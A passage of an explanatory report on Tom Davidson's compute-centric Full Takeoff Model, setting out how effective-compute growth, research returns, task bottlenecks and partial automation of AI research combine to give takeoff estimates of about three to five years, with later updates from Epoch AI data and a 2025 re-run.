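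The share of the world's computing power used by one training run can rise much faster because nobody has to build new factories. Drew Lohn of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated for Davidson that the world's graphics chips could do about 2 × 10²⁸ operations in a year, or ten times that if phone and computer processors were included. Davidson thought one training run could use at most a tenth of the total, for example by taking 30% of the world's computing power for four months. That was 1,000 to 10,000 times the largest run of 2022. He expected developers to use up much of this room before takeoff, leaving space for a further 10- to 100-fold increase by 2030. After wake-up, he thought the share might double or triple each year until it reached the limit.

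#### Research

For the other two terms, Davidson fitted a relationship between research and results to historical data:

efficiency = a constant × (all research done so far)ʳ

The exponent r, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Davidson estimated r at about 5 for hardware, so doubling cumulative research gives 2⁵ = 32 times as much computation per dollar. He estimated it at about 1.25 for software, so the same doubling makes algorithms about 2.4 times as efficient. Each doubling takes as much new research as all the earlier work combined, so progress slows on a fixed budget, and research spending has to keep growing to maintain the pace.

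Growth rates follow the same rule. Cumulative spending on hardware research had been growing by about 5% a year, which gives 5 × 5% = 25% annual growth in computation per dollar. Davidson expected annual hardware research budgets to grow by 17% a year after wake-up, which would eventually raise growth in computation per dollar to 5 × 17% = 85% a year. The rise would be slow because one year's larger budget adds little to a total built up over several decades. If budget growth rises from 5% to 17% a year, growth in cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach 10%. For software, he expected cumulative research to grow by about 25% a year, which gives 1.25 × 25% ≈ 31% annual growth, or a doubling every 2.2 years.

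The software figure is the less reliable of the two. Most studies of particular fields had found algorithms doubling in efficiency every one or two years. Davidson assumed 2.5 years for general AI, to be cautious, and called his estimate of past research spending shaky. Since r is one growth rate divided by the other, an error in either makes r wrong too. If software had improved twice as fast for the same research, r would double to 2.5.

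### Eight years without help from AI

Davidson first estimated how long takeoff would last if people kept building better AI but used it only for demonstrations. The gap between partial and full automation is four orders of magnitude, and the growing share of the world's chips accounts for one of them. Better software, cheaper computation and a larger supply of chips together add about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so the other three take about eight years (3 ÷ 0.4 = 7.5).

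The share rises while the other three are growing, so it adds no extra time. The largest run grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year for about the first three years, which closes about half the gap. Growth then slows to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, and closing the rest takes nearly five more years.

A narrower gap shortens takeoff more than proportionally. If the gap is only two orders of magnitude, the larger share covers half of it, and takeoff lasts two or three years rather than four. In an extreme case, one developer might buy most of a leading chip maker's output for a year, make the largest training run 100 times as big, and cross the gap almost at once.

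With the same gap of four, Cotra's earlier growth rates, 28% a year for each of the three terms, would give 11 years.

### How fast the inputs have grown

The inputs have grown much faster than in Davidson's calculation. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year. Multiplying these two rates (3.5 × 1.49) gives roughly the fivefold growth in computation.

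Software progress is much harder to measure. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess was that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls tenfold each year. He gave an 80% chance that the true figure was between twofold and fiftyfold.

| Orders of magnitude a year | Davidson's sum without AI help | Epoch AI's recent figures |
|---|---|---|
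| Software efficiency | 0.13 | about 1 (0.3 to 1.7) |
| Computation per dollar | 0.11, rising | 0.17 |
| Spending on the largest run | 0.4, then 0.1 | 0.54 |
| Total | 0.7, then 0.4 | about 1.7 |

At 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, a gap of four orders of magnitude would close in less than two and a half years. Even if software improves only threefold a year, the total rate is about 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, and the gap would close in about three and a half years.

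Some of the difference was already visible when Davidson wrote. A slide deck on the model, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, put growth over the previous decade at about one order of magnitude a year, with 0.5 from spending, 0.1 from cheaper computation and 0.4 from algorithms. Davidson forecast slower growth because he expected spending to run into limits and was unsure that progress towards AGI would match progress on narrow tests.

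#### Why estimates of software progress differ

Estimates of software progress range from about threefold to 60-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of roughly three- or fourfold, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives four- to eightfold, calibrated on two families of Meta's Llama models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold for models released between 2023 and 2025, measured by the fall in the computation developers need to match an ability that others have already reached.

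Epoch AI gives several reasons for the spread. Companies often do not publish how much computation they used, and AI soon scores too well on a test for it to show further improvement. Most studies leave out much of the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text, which now matters a great deal. Ho also accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism that one of his earlier estimates may be up to nine times too fast because it assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time.

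An improvement may raise efficiency more in a large training run than in a small one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats the gain from a new method as a function of the amount of computation. Replacing an older type of language model, the LSTM, with the modern Transformer made training 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The paper estimates that the total gain from new methods is over 20,000-fold at 10²³ operations, but this is a long extrapolation, since the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸.

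If this is right, the terms in Davidson's identity are not independent. Some of what researchers have counted as software progress came from using a few good ideas at ever larger scale, and that part of the progress would slow if computation stopped growing.

A higher estimate of software progress can also widen the gap. Davidson assumed that better algorithms accounted for a factor of three between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which came out 15 months apart. If software was already improving tenfold a year, that factor would be nearly 18. Each of his two steps would then be about 3.3 orders of magnitude instead of 2.5, and the gap would be 6.5 instead of 5. Dividing the old gap by the new, faster rate therefore underestimates how long takeoff would last.

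### Limits on further scaling

Epoch AI finds that the length of training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expects it to reach about nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, it makes more economic sense to start later with better chips and algorithms. If runs stopped getting longer, training computation would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, though developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

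Chip production is a harder limit. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Leading developers' computing power has grown faster because they have taken a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Most AI computing power still belongs to others, so the leading developers' share can still rise, but Epoch AI thinks the top companies may hold much more of it within a few years. Their computing power could then grow only about as fast as total production. Speeding up production would be difficult because investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

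Davidson expected the same pattern of fast growth while the share rises and slower growth afterwards. But growth in the slower phase now looks faster than he assumed. Chips alone, growing 2.5-fold a year, would add 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, about twice his initial figure for chip supply and chip quality combined. If software also improved threefold a year, the total would be about 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, and a gap of four orders of magnitude would take about four and a half years to close, or about three years if software improved tenfold. Both estimates assume that software keeps improving at the same rate when growth in computation slows, which is doubtful if software gains depend on scale.

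### Whether one scale can describe uneven abilities

The calculation measures AI ability on a single scale, but AI is far better at some tasks than others. It beat the best human Go players years before it could write a competent essay.

The scale can still be useful if AI finds some tasks much harder than others. The gap between partial and full automation is then larger, and the end of takeoff depends on the few hardest tasks. AI might do 95% of cognitive work for years before it can do the rest. The model provides little information about this stage. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains that Davidson estimated how much training the 20% and 100% marks need and interpolated everything in between.

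A bigger problem is that developers can change the order in which tasks are automated, which a single scale of effective compute treats as fixed. They choose what to train AI on, and they can pay for thousands of worked solutions in one field and none in another. Ho argues that better data may account for most software progress, and much of that data targets particular tasks. A tenfold gain on those tasks may come with a much smaller gain on tasks that nobody has collected data for. Takeoff ends only when the hardest tasks are automated, so the measured speed is probably too high for the last part of the gap.

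Longer thinking also helps some tasks more than others, and it should help most where checking an answer is easier than finding it. OpenAI found that letting a model produce 100 solutions to a maths problem and pick the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times as large. Davidson thought longer thinking could cut the training needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

AI models' abilities are so far only modestly uneven across the skills people measure. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on its general index of AI ability, 166 points to 164, but trailed it in software engineering, 164 to 167. The best score on the general index has been rising by 14 points a year, so if points on the two scales are comparable, a three-point gap equals less than three months of progress. The unevenness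 across all paid work is surely greater, because test-makers favour tasks with answers that are easy to check.

The length of takeoff depends especially on how early AI research is automated relative to other tasks. The reviewer saw reasons to expect this to happen early. Much of the work is coding, computers can often check the results, and few companies are better placed than AI developers to reorganise their work around AI. But research also takes deep understanding and creativity, which could make it one of the last tasks to be automated. If it is automated early, AI will speed up its own development for most of the way from 20% to 100% automation, and eight years is too long an estimate for that step.

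## How partial automation speeds up AI progress

The eight-year estimate of takeoff assumes that people use AI only for demonstrations until it can do every cognitive task. But companies would put AI to work as soon as it could do a fifth of those tasks, and some of the work would be research on better AI. Davidson designed the Full Takeoff Model, an economic simulation that Epoch AI programmed, to calculate how much time this saves.

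### The loop, step by step

The simulation advances through time in small steps. Each step has five parts:

1. The model works out the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. It converts effective compute into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. In the best-guess run, AI can perform 20% of tasks at 10³² operations (measured at 2020 efficiency) and all of them at 10³⁶.
3. It checks whether the world has enough computing power to replace everyone who does those tasks. If so, those people move to the tasks that remain.
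4. It calculates the output of software research, hardware research and the ordinary economy.
5. The research improves algorithms and chips, and a larger economy pays for more chips. The next training run is therefore bigger, and the calculation starts again.

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* treats the human workforce and the economy's general productivity as following paths that AI does not affect, so neither is part of the loop.

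Better algorithms and chips make the largest training run more powerful, so AI can do more kinds of task. They also let developers run more copies of AI on the tasks it can already do. Software gains spread faster than hardware gains because a better algorithm can run on existing chips immediately, while manufacturers have to produce chips with a better design and sometimes build a new factory first.

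Some tasks in the model need equipment, so neither people nor AI can do them alone. The *Takeoff speeds report* assigns equipment about 30% of the tasks in hardware research and half of those in the wider economy. In software research, the computing power used for experiments serves as the equipment.

The wider economy contributes least to the loop. If AI raises economic growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run grows only four percentage points faster. Davidson's report calls this assumption cautious because demand for chips would probably draw a lot of AI labour into making them.

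#### When AI matters more than hiring

AI adds little to research effort at first. In a simplified version of the model, AI's contribution to the growth of research effort equals the share of tasks it does multiplied by the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows at 100% a year and AI does 10% of software research, AI adds 10 percentage points to annual growth in research effort. Davidson expected extra human investment to add 25 points, so AI contributes more than that investment only once it does about a quarter of the tasks.

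The threshold for hardware research is also about a quarter. For spending on chips it is about 45%, because so much of the wider economy's output comes from equipment. The simplified version leaves out bottlenecks, and Davidson thought 35% was more realistic for software. Early in takeoff, then, the speed depends mainly on how fast people invest.

### How much more work gets done

To calculate output when AI does some tasks and people do the rest, the model uses a formula from economics called a constant elasticity of substitution function. It treats research, or the whole economy, as a long list of tasks that all contribute to one result. Extra work on one task can partly make up for too little work on another, and a number called rho (ρ) sets how well. For equally important tasks, the formula is:

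output = (average of input^ρ across all tasks)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is 1, work on one task substitutes perfectly for work on another, so only the total amount of work matters. If ρ is a large negative number, the scarcest input limits output, so a firm with a million engines and four wheels can build only one car. If ρ is 0, output is in practice a product of the inputs, and more work on any task always helps, though by less and less. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, which makes work on one task a rather poor substitute for work on another.

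Suppose people divide their time evenly among 100 equally important tasks, and AI takes over 50 of them. Everyone moves to the other 50, which now get twice as much labour each. AI must at least keep pace on its own 50 tasks, or it would not have replaced people there. Output therefore at least doubles. In general, if AI does a share x of the tasks, output rises by a factor of at least:

1/(1 − x)

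AI can also do far more of its own tasks than people ever did, because extra copies are cheap. With a negative ρ, this helps only up to a point. As AI's input grows without limit, its tasks drop out of the average and only the human half remains. Each of those tasks has twice its old input, so output is (0.5 × 2^−0.5)^−2 = 8 times what it was. The general upper limit is:

1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

At a ρ of −0.5, the exponent is 3. The table shows this limit beside two others for stronger bottlenecks.

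| Share of tasks AI does | Smallest rise in output | Largest rise, ρ = −0.5 | Largest rise, ρ = −1 | Largest rise, ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25-fold | 2-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 8-fold | 4-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 75% | 4-fold | 64-fold | 16-fold | 8-fold |

These figures leave out tasks that need equipment. They apply to research as well as to GDP, and they multiply with any increase in human effort. If hiring doubles the work on chip design and AI doubles it again, the total is four times as large.

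Where output falls between the limits depends on how many copies of AI are working. Davidson expected AI research to use a great many copies, with software research alone soon taking 10% or 20% of the world's computing power. The *Takeoff speeds report* also assumes that an AI able to do all of a researcher's work would be worth about 60 people. That figure is the product of three rough guesses: threefold because AI needs no sleep or leisure, twofold for better motivation and tenfold for faster thinking. Research is hard to divide up, so one mind working for 1,000 years should achieve more than 1,000 minds working for one year, but not 1,000 times more. Davidson therefore counts a thousandfold difference in speed as only a tenfold gain.

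### How much time the loop saves

A short calculation shows how these gains affect the length of takeoff. Let y be the share of the effective compute gap still to cross, which falls from 1 to 0. Suppose the share of tasks that AI cannot yet do falls at the same rate, and progress speeds up in proportion to research output. AI then multiplies the speed by 1/yⁿ, where n is 1 at the lower limit on output and 3 at the upper limit. Without AI's help, the crossing takes one unit of time. With it, the crossing takes:

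time = ∫₀¹ yⁿ dy = 1/(n + 1)

The loop therefore cuts the crossing time to between a half and a quarter. Most of the acceleration comes late. The first half of the gap takes three quarters of the total time even when n is 1, and 94% when n is 3. People who judged the speed of takeoff by its first half would expect the second half to take far longer than it does.

In the full simulation, AI's help shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, from roughly 12 years to five with Davidson's best-guess inputs. A footnote in the edition of his summary on the Open Philanthropy website gets the same factor from a slightly different sum. It starts the clock when AI already does 20% of the tasks, so y falls from 0.8 rather than from 1:

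0.8 ÷ (0.8² ÷ 2) = 2.5

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because it depends on using the lower limit, where n is 1. With an n of 3, this sum would give a factor of nearly 8. The simulation lets AI do more than the lower limit allows, but it also includes several sources of delay that the sum leaves out.

One of these is that new ideas get harder to find. Suppose cumulative research has been growing steadily at 25% a year, and AI then doubles the amount of research done each year. Cumulative research grows at 50% a year at first, but at only 36% after two years and 31% after four, because each year's work adds to a larger total. The boost from a single round of automation therefore fades, and AI has to keep taking over more tasks to keep progress fast. A wider gap gives each boost more time to fade. Human decisions also set how quickly developers move existing chips into the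 largest training run. AI does not speed up this step, which accounts for about a quarter of the best-guess gap.

The result also depends on how the tasks are spread along the gap. If AI can do most of them only near the end, it contributes little until then and the loop saves less time. Nobody has measured this spread, and the report calls its method of filling in the values between 20% and 100% "pretty hacky".

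### When investors wake up

The model contains one abrupt change, which happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks and governments and companies "wake up" to its value. Annual growth in human effort and equipment for hardware research then rises from about 4% to 17%, and annual growth in human effort for software research rises from 20% to 25%.

Davidson calculated that AI could by then add roughly $3 trillion a year to the world economy. The threshold is a guess, and a footnote in the Open Philanthropy edition gives it as 3%. Davidson expected impressive demonstrations to persuade investors well before AI was earning that much.

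Wake-up changes how fast research budgets grow but does not raise them all at once. Davidson worried that this made the model too slow, because budgets might more than double almost immediately. On the other hand, the model assumes that investors will keep paying, without calculating whether AI companies can earn enough to justify the next training run. If they could not, the loop would be much weaker.

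Astral Codex Ten pointed out in 2023 that a single moment of wake-up is a simplification, because real investors change their minds gradually. It also said that the model's wake-up date, around 2034, was already far too late. Spending since then bears this out. Epoch AI finds that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, a pace the model doesn't predict until after wake-up.

An early surge in AI investment brings powerful AI sooner but does not necessarily shorten takeoff. If developers are already using a large share of the world's chips for one training run when AI reaches the 20% mark, they can't increase that share much further and must wait for new chips and better algorithms.

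### If AI research comes first

The model assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. When AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it might already do 40% of the tasks in hardware and software research. By the formulas above, research output would then be 1.7 to 4.6 times as high as without AI, rather than the 1.25 to 2 times expected if AI did only 20% of research tasks.

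This head start shortens takeoff because AI is already speeding up its own development when takeoff begins. In the simple calculation with an n of 1, suppose the share of research that AI can do rises from 40% to 100% while the share of all tasks it can do rises from 20% to 100%. AI's contribution to its own development then shortens takeoff by a factor of 3.3, compared with 2.5 without the head start.

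A head start has the opposite effect on a takeoff measured within AI research. Going from automating 20% of research tasks to automating 100% takes longer than the same step for all tasks, because the early part happens before AI has sped up progress much.

Davidson expected little delay in deploying AI in research and chip-making, because companies there face fewer regulations and don't have to win over customers who distrust AI. This is a reason to expect early use of AI in research, but it is weaker evidence about whether the hardest research tasks will be easy for AI.

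### Longer thinking in place of larger training runs

Developers can also make up for a smaller training run by letting the trained AI think for longer. A training run a tenth of the size that full automation would otherwise need might be enough if the AI could then think for 100 times as long.

Such a trade is affordable because training takes so much more computation than running. Davidson's best guess is that AGI takes 10³⁶ operations to train and 10¹⁶ operations a second to run. If the training run lasts about four months, or 10⁷ seconds, the chips must do 10²⁹ operations a second, enough to run 10¹³ copies:

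10³⁶ ÷ 10⁷ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 10¹³

That is ten trillion AIs, compared with the tens of thousands of people who work on software for the most advanced systems. Even with a tiny fraction of those copies, developers would have more researchers than they could hire.

In Davidson's example, a developer trains an AI with 10³⁴ operations, a hundredth of what AGI needs. The developer has enough computing power to run 100 billion AGIs, and uses it to let the weaker AI think for longer. The weaker AI might then do as much work as one billion AGIs, a hundredth of what full AGI would have done with the same computing power.

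Adding this trade to the model brings full automation about five years closer in the best-guess run. Its effect on the length of takeoff is less clear. If longer thinking lowered the training needed for full automation by two orders of magnitude and didn't change the training needed to reach the 20% mark, the gap would shrink from four orders of magnitude to two. But longer thinking would probably help AI reach the 20% mark sooner too.

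The trade also depends on AGI taking a lot of compute to train. If training took only 10³⁰ operations and the compute needed to run each copy stayed the same, the training chips could run about ten million copies rather than ten trillion. That is still a large workforce, but it leaves much less compute for longer thinking.

### What supports the value of rho

The evidence for a ρ of −0.5 is thin. Davidson describes that evidence as weakly relevant, and Astral Codex Ten reports that the number comes from the economic settings most like this one. Other economists agree at least that ρ is negative. Jones and Tonetti fitted a model of automation to historical data and also concluded that work on one task is a poor substitute for work on another. In their forecast, this limits growth so much that faster automation raises output by only 4% by 2040.

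Historical data mostly record modest changes, such as firms using somewhat more machinery when it gets cheaper. The model applies the same ρ when AI multiplies the amount of work done on some tasks by thousands. Firms may find it easy to replace a little human work but very hard to replace the last of it. If so, a ρ estimated from historical data would overstate how easily AI could replace the remaining human work.

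Davidson made what he called a wild guess about how much equipment would limit progress. He thought that with unlimited AGIs but no additional equipment, GDP would rise about sixfold and progress in hardware research about a hundredfold. The estimates differ because better thinking can get a lot more out of each experiment, but it cannot help builders put up many more houses with the same cranes.

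#### If bottlenecks are stronger

Changing ρ has only a modest effect on the simple sum. At a ρ of −1, the upper limit on output gives an n of 2, and the loop shortens the crossing by at most a factor of 3. At a ρ of −2, the factor is at most 2.5. Even if the scarcest task alone determined output, the factor would still be 2.

That last factor of 2 comes entirely from people moving to the tasks AI cannot do. The model assumes that they move at once and are just as productive in their new work. If nobody moved and AI took over half the tasks, output would rise at most fourfold at a ρ of −0.5, and might not rise at all. If nobody moved and output depended only on the scarcest task, output would not rise however many copies of AI were running.

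How quickly people can move to the remaining work is therefore at least as important as ρ. Moving should be fairly easy when AI takes over part of a job, since a programmer who no longer writes routine code can design experiments instead. It is much harder when AI takes over a whole occupation and the remaining work needs different skills. For example, a chip designer cannot quickly become a technician who repairs chip factory machines.

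Astral Codex Ten tried the online version of the model and found it hard to stop progress from accelerating without choosing values that seemed out of line with ordinary economics. But it added that having 100 million AI workers without bodies would be unusual, and that bottlenecks might be worse than any economist has seen.

#### If the list of tasks changes

The model uses a fixed list of tasks, but automation tends to create new ones. Researchers who use AI to write code may have to spend more time checking it, and a laboratory that can test ten times as many ideas needs somebody to decide which are worth testing. Suppose AI does 50 of 100 equally important research tasks, and 25 new tasks then appear that only people can do. AI's share of the tasks falls from 50% to 40%, and the smallest rise in output falls from 2-fold to 1.7-fold.

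The *Takeoff speeds report* argues that its formula partly allows for new kinds of work. When AI does a task very cheaply, that task's share of the economy shrinks and the tasks left to people become more important, much as health care and education have grown relative to farming. The report treats new work as a new use of the tasks AI could not yet do.

This handles new work that resembles the old human work, but not new work that is harder than anything on the original list. Takeoff is measured using the tasks of 2020, so AI could reach 100% on that list while people were still doing essential research that did not exist in 2020. Takeoff would be over by that measure, but people would still be holding back AI progress.

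The list of tasks could also change in ways that make automation easier. Companies may reorganise their work to suit AI and drop steps that only made sense for people. Automating one task can also make related tasks easier to automate. For example, an AI that writes a report may no longer need a person to format the data for it. The model leaves out these changes too, so it is unclear whether using a fixed list makes its predicted takeoff too fast or too slow.

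## Where the four-year estimate comes from

The Full Takeoff Model has given takeoff lengths from under two years to 12, depending on its inputs. The best-known results lie between three and five years, and Davidson's summary reaches them in stages:

| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple sum, without AI's help | about 8 years |
| Full simulation, without AI's help | about 12 years |
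| Full simulation, with AI's help and best-guess inputs | about 5 years |
| Median of many runs with varied inputs | about 4 years |
| The same, if AI research may be easier to automate than other work | about 3 years (2.9) |

The full simulation gives a longer takeoff than the simple sum because it includes bottlenecks the sum omits. The four-year estimate comes from varying the inputs, which lowers the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude. At the same average speed, the narrower gap takes 5 × 3.3 ÷ 4 ≈ 4 years to cross. The head start from early automation of AI research would then reduce the estimate to three years.

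Other results from the same model are also close to four years. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on the model's website, gives a median of 3.6 years. Its median date for full automation is 2045, compared with 2043 in Davidson's summary, so the inputs probably differed slightly. For software and hardware research tasks alone, the median is 4.3 years. With its original settings, the online version of the model reached 20% automation in about 2036 and full automation in about 2040. A 2025 re-analysis gave the original takeoff as four years.

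Most readers will know the figure of three years from the abstract of Davidson's report, but people who have used the online version are more likely to remember four. The difference matters little, since the model's range of plausible answers is far wider than one year.

### Ten thousand runs

To find that range, Davidson and Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs. For most inputs, Davidson had chosen a cautious value, a best guess and an aggressive value. Each run had an even chance of drawing from the cautious or the aggressive side of the best guess. Equal ratios were equally likely, so a value was as likely to fall between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. For the training needed for AGI, they used Cotra's distribution with small changes.

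Some inputs were correlated. In runs where spending on software research grew quickly, spending on chips usually did too, and in runs where AGI needed a lot of training, the gap between partial and full automation tended to be wide. Davidson suspects that he made these correlations too strong, which would produce too many extreme results. But no input could fall outside the range he had set for it, which would produce too few.

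A run could also contradict what people already knew about AI. For example, a training requirement of 10³⁰ operations for AGI and a gap of six orders of magnitude would put the 20% mark at 10²⁴ operations, which the largest training run of 2022 had already passed. Whenever a run implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, the program kept the training requirement and drew the other inputs again. This removed many wide gaps and lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

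The table shows the results beside Davidson's own forecast. A 20th percentile of 1.2 years, for example, means that takeoff lasted 1.2 years or less in a fifth of the runs.

| Percentile | Simulation, all tasks | Simulation, AI research | Davidson's forecast, all tasks | Davidson's forecast, AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 | 5 |
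| 80th | 7.6 | 9.6 | 10 | 12 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 | 25 |
| 99th | 28 | 30.7 | – | – |

The summary's text gives the simulation's 90th percentile as about 11 years, but its table gives 12.5 years. The difference does not affect the median.

These figures exclude the 10% to 20% of runs that did not reach full automation by 2100. Most of those runs probably had very high training requirements, which tend to go with long takeoffs, so excluding them makes takeoff look somewhat shorter.

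### Davidson's own forecast

Davidson adjusted the simulation's results using his own judgment to reach his forecast. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mainly because AI ability might increase suddenly. He also made takeoff generally about 30% longer, because companies need time to gather data, start using AI in their research and move people to new tasks. He allowed for ordinary testing and gradual release, but not for an unusually large effort to slow down out of fear of catastrophe.

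The two adjustments nearly cancel at the median, which moves from 2.9 years to 3. But they widen the range on both sides, and the 90th percentile rises from 12.5 years to 20. Davidson's estimate is therefore much more uncertain than the simulation's.

He also made the best case he could for each extreme. For a fast takeoff, he pointed to a simpler model that gives between six months and two years but leaves out how uneven AI's abilities are. For a slow takeoff, he pointed to chess, Go and draughts, where AI took decades to go from beginner to champion. If it took decades to cross the human range in one game, a forecast that AI will cross that range in nearly all paid work in under ten years needs a good explanation.

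Davidson offered several reasons why full automation might come sooner than the history of game-playing programs suggests. Older methods improved more slowly than machine learning does, investment in game-playing programs grew slowly, and AI did not help to write them. The relevant range of human ability may also be the narrower one among paid players. These reasons are plausible, but he thought the question needed much more work.

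### Which inputs matter most

Davidson also moved each input from its cautious to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. He concluded that these seven matter most for the length of takeoff, in this order:

1. the training needed for AGI
2. the gap between partial and full automation
3. how much research effort goes to waste when more people or AIs work at once
4. the returns to software research
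5. how much easier AI research is to automate than other work
6. how much the research tasks that AI cannot do hold back the rest
7. how far longer thinking can replace training

The third input matters because AI would add a huge number of researchers, who would duplicate some of each other's work and sometimes have to wait for each other's results. In a later model, Epoch AI based its estimate of this lost efficiency on the chess program Stockfish, where the speed of progress was proportional to labour raised to the power of 0.4. Doubling the labour then makes progress about 1.3 times as fast, and ten times the labour makes it about 2.5 times as fast.

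An input can rank high because takeoff is very sensitive to it or because Davidson was very unsure of its value. Both are true of the training needed for AGI. The method also changes one input at a time, so it can miss cases where two inputs matter much more together than apart.

#### Why easier AGI means a faster takeoff

If AGI needs little training, the gap between partial and full automation can only be narrow. Developers also reach the 20% mark while still using a small share of the world's chips, so they can cross much of that gap just by using a larger share.

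Davidson repeated the simulation with a median training requirement of about 10³¹ operations instead of 10³⁶. The median takeoff time fell from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the 90th percentile from 12.5 to 6.1. The median for AI research fell much less, from 4.3 years to 3.7. The median date of full automation moved from 2043 to about 2034.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's own estimate of the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year rises from about 25% to about 40% with the lower requirement. So if AGI needs much less training than he assumed, and the rest of his model is right, takeoff will probably be shorter than his headline figure.

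#### Why a wider gap brings AGI sooner

The effect of the gap's size depends on which end of the gap is held fixed. Suppose AGI needs 10³⁶ operations. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, AI reaches the 20% mark at 10³² operations. With a gap of six, it reaches that mark at 10³⁰, which is much sooner. Takeoff then lasts longer but ends earlier, because AI helps with research for longer.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* reports that making takeoff two years shorter delays full automation by three years, which means the 20% mark comes five years later.

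### The 2025 re-run

In the simulation, software efficiency improves faster as full automation approaches. Its median doubling time is 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, 1.2 years when it is two years away, and about ten weeks when it is one year away. By most estimates, real software was already improving at least threefold a year by 2025, which means doubling in under eight months. This suggests that the model started from too slow a pace, and is not evidence that full automation was less than two years away.

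A re-run of the model in early 2025 corrected this. It made two changes:

- **Faster inputs.** Effective compute grew about twelvefold a year, from a fourfold rise in computation and a threefold gain in software. The original settings had it growing only about 2.5-fold. This change alone moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034.
- **A lower training requirement.** The re-run assumed that the best AI of 2024 could already do 2.5% of AI research tasks. This brought the training needed for full automation down from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², and on its own moved full automation to 2032.

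Together, the changes put full automation in late 2028. The re-run then allowed for shortages of money and researchers that might slow growth, and included more cautious and more aggressive assumptions. The resulting dates ranged from 2026 to 2035, with an average of about 2030. The date from the most aggressive version now looks too early.

In the re-run, the estimated length of takeoff fell from four years to two or three. This fits a simple calculation: at twelvefold growth a year, a gap of four orders of magnitude closes in 3.7 years even if AI does not speed up the growth. The comparison with Davidson's figures is loose, though, because the re-run sometimes measured takeoff over AI research tasks and sometimes over all tasks.

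#### The weakest step

The estimate of faster growth in inputs is based on measurements, though the measurements of software are poor. The claim that AI could do 2.5% of research tasks was a guess within a range of 1% to 10%. It drew on tests by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in which models from 2024 did about as well on software tasks as a good researcher given half an hour. On harder research engineering problems, they matched people who had worked for about four hours. The guess also drew on interviews in which AI researchers said they expected software engineering to be automated first. None of this evidence measures how much of a researcher's work AI could take over.

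Choosing another number from the range would make little difference. In the model's code, moving from 1% to 10% of tasks takes only about a tenfold increase in effective compute, or about a year's growth at the newer rates.

The shape of the curve matters much more. With Davidson's best-guess gap of four orders of magnitude, the code puts 0% automation six orders of magnitude below full automation, and 5% automation needs less than four times as much effective compute as 0%. So if AI can do any measurable share of research, the model implies that full automation is at most about six orders of magnitude away. This limit comes from the way the model fills in the curve, and no observation supports it.

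The *Takeoff speeds report* itself expected the distance from 1% to 20% to be at least about as large as the distance from 20% to 100%. The total distance from 1% to 100% would then be at least eight orders of magnitude. If the AI of 2024 could do 1% of research tasks, full automation would need about 10³⁵ operations. The re-run's most cautious version combines this wider curve with a sharp slowdown in the growth of inputs, and puts full automation in the mid-2030s.

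The re-run is therefore better evidence about how long takeoff would last than about when it would happen. Takeoff is shorter in the re-run mainly because inputs grow faster, while its date also depends on how capable AI was in 2024 and how much further it had to go.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

In March 2025, Epoch AI released a second model of AI and the economy, *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), which has a loop similar to Davidson's.

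Davidson set the growth rate of spending by hand, with a faster rate once investors recognize AI's potential, whereas in *GATE* a hypothetical planner looks ahead and chooses the spending that gives people the best lifetime consumption. Because full automation would be worth so much, the planner invests heavily from the start. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Actual spending in 2024 was about $200 billion.

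Potlogea and Ho tried to make the planner behave more like real investors. They assumed that AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, and that investors see a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks. The planner still spent about 15% of world output. They could not say which missing feature explains the rest of the difference, and they called the model's default forecast of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

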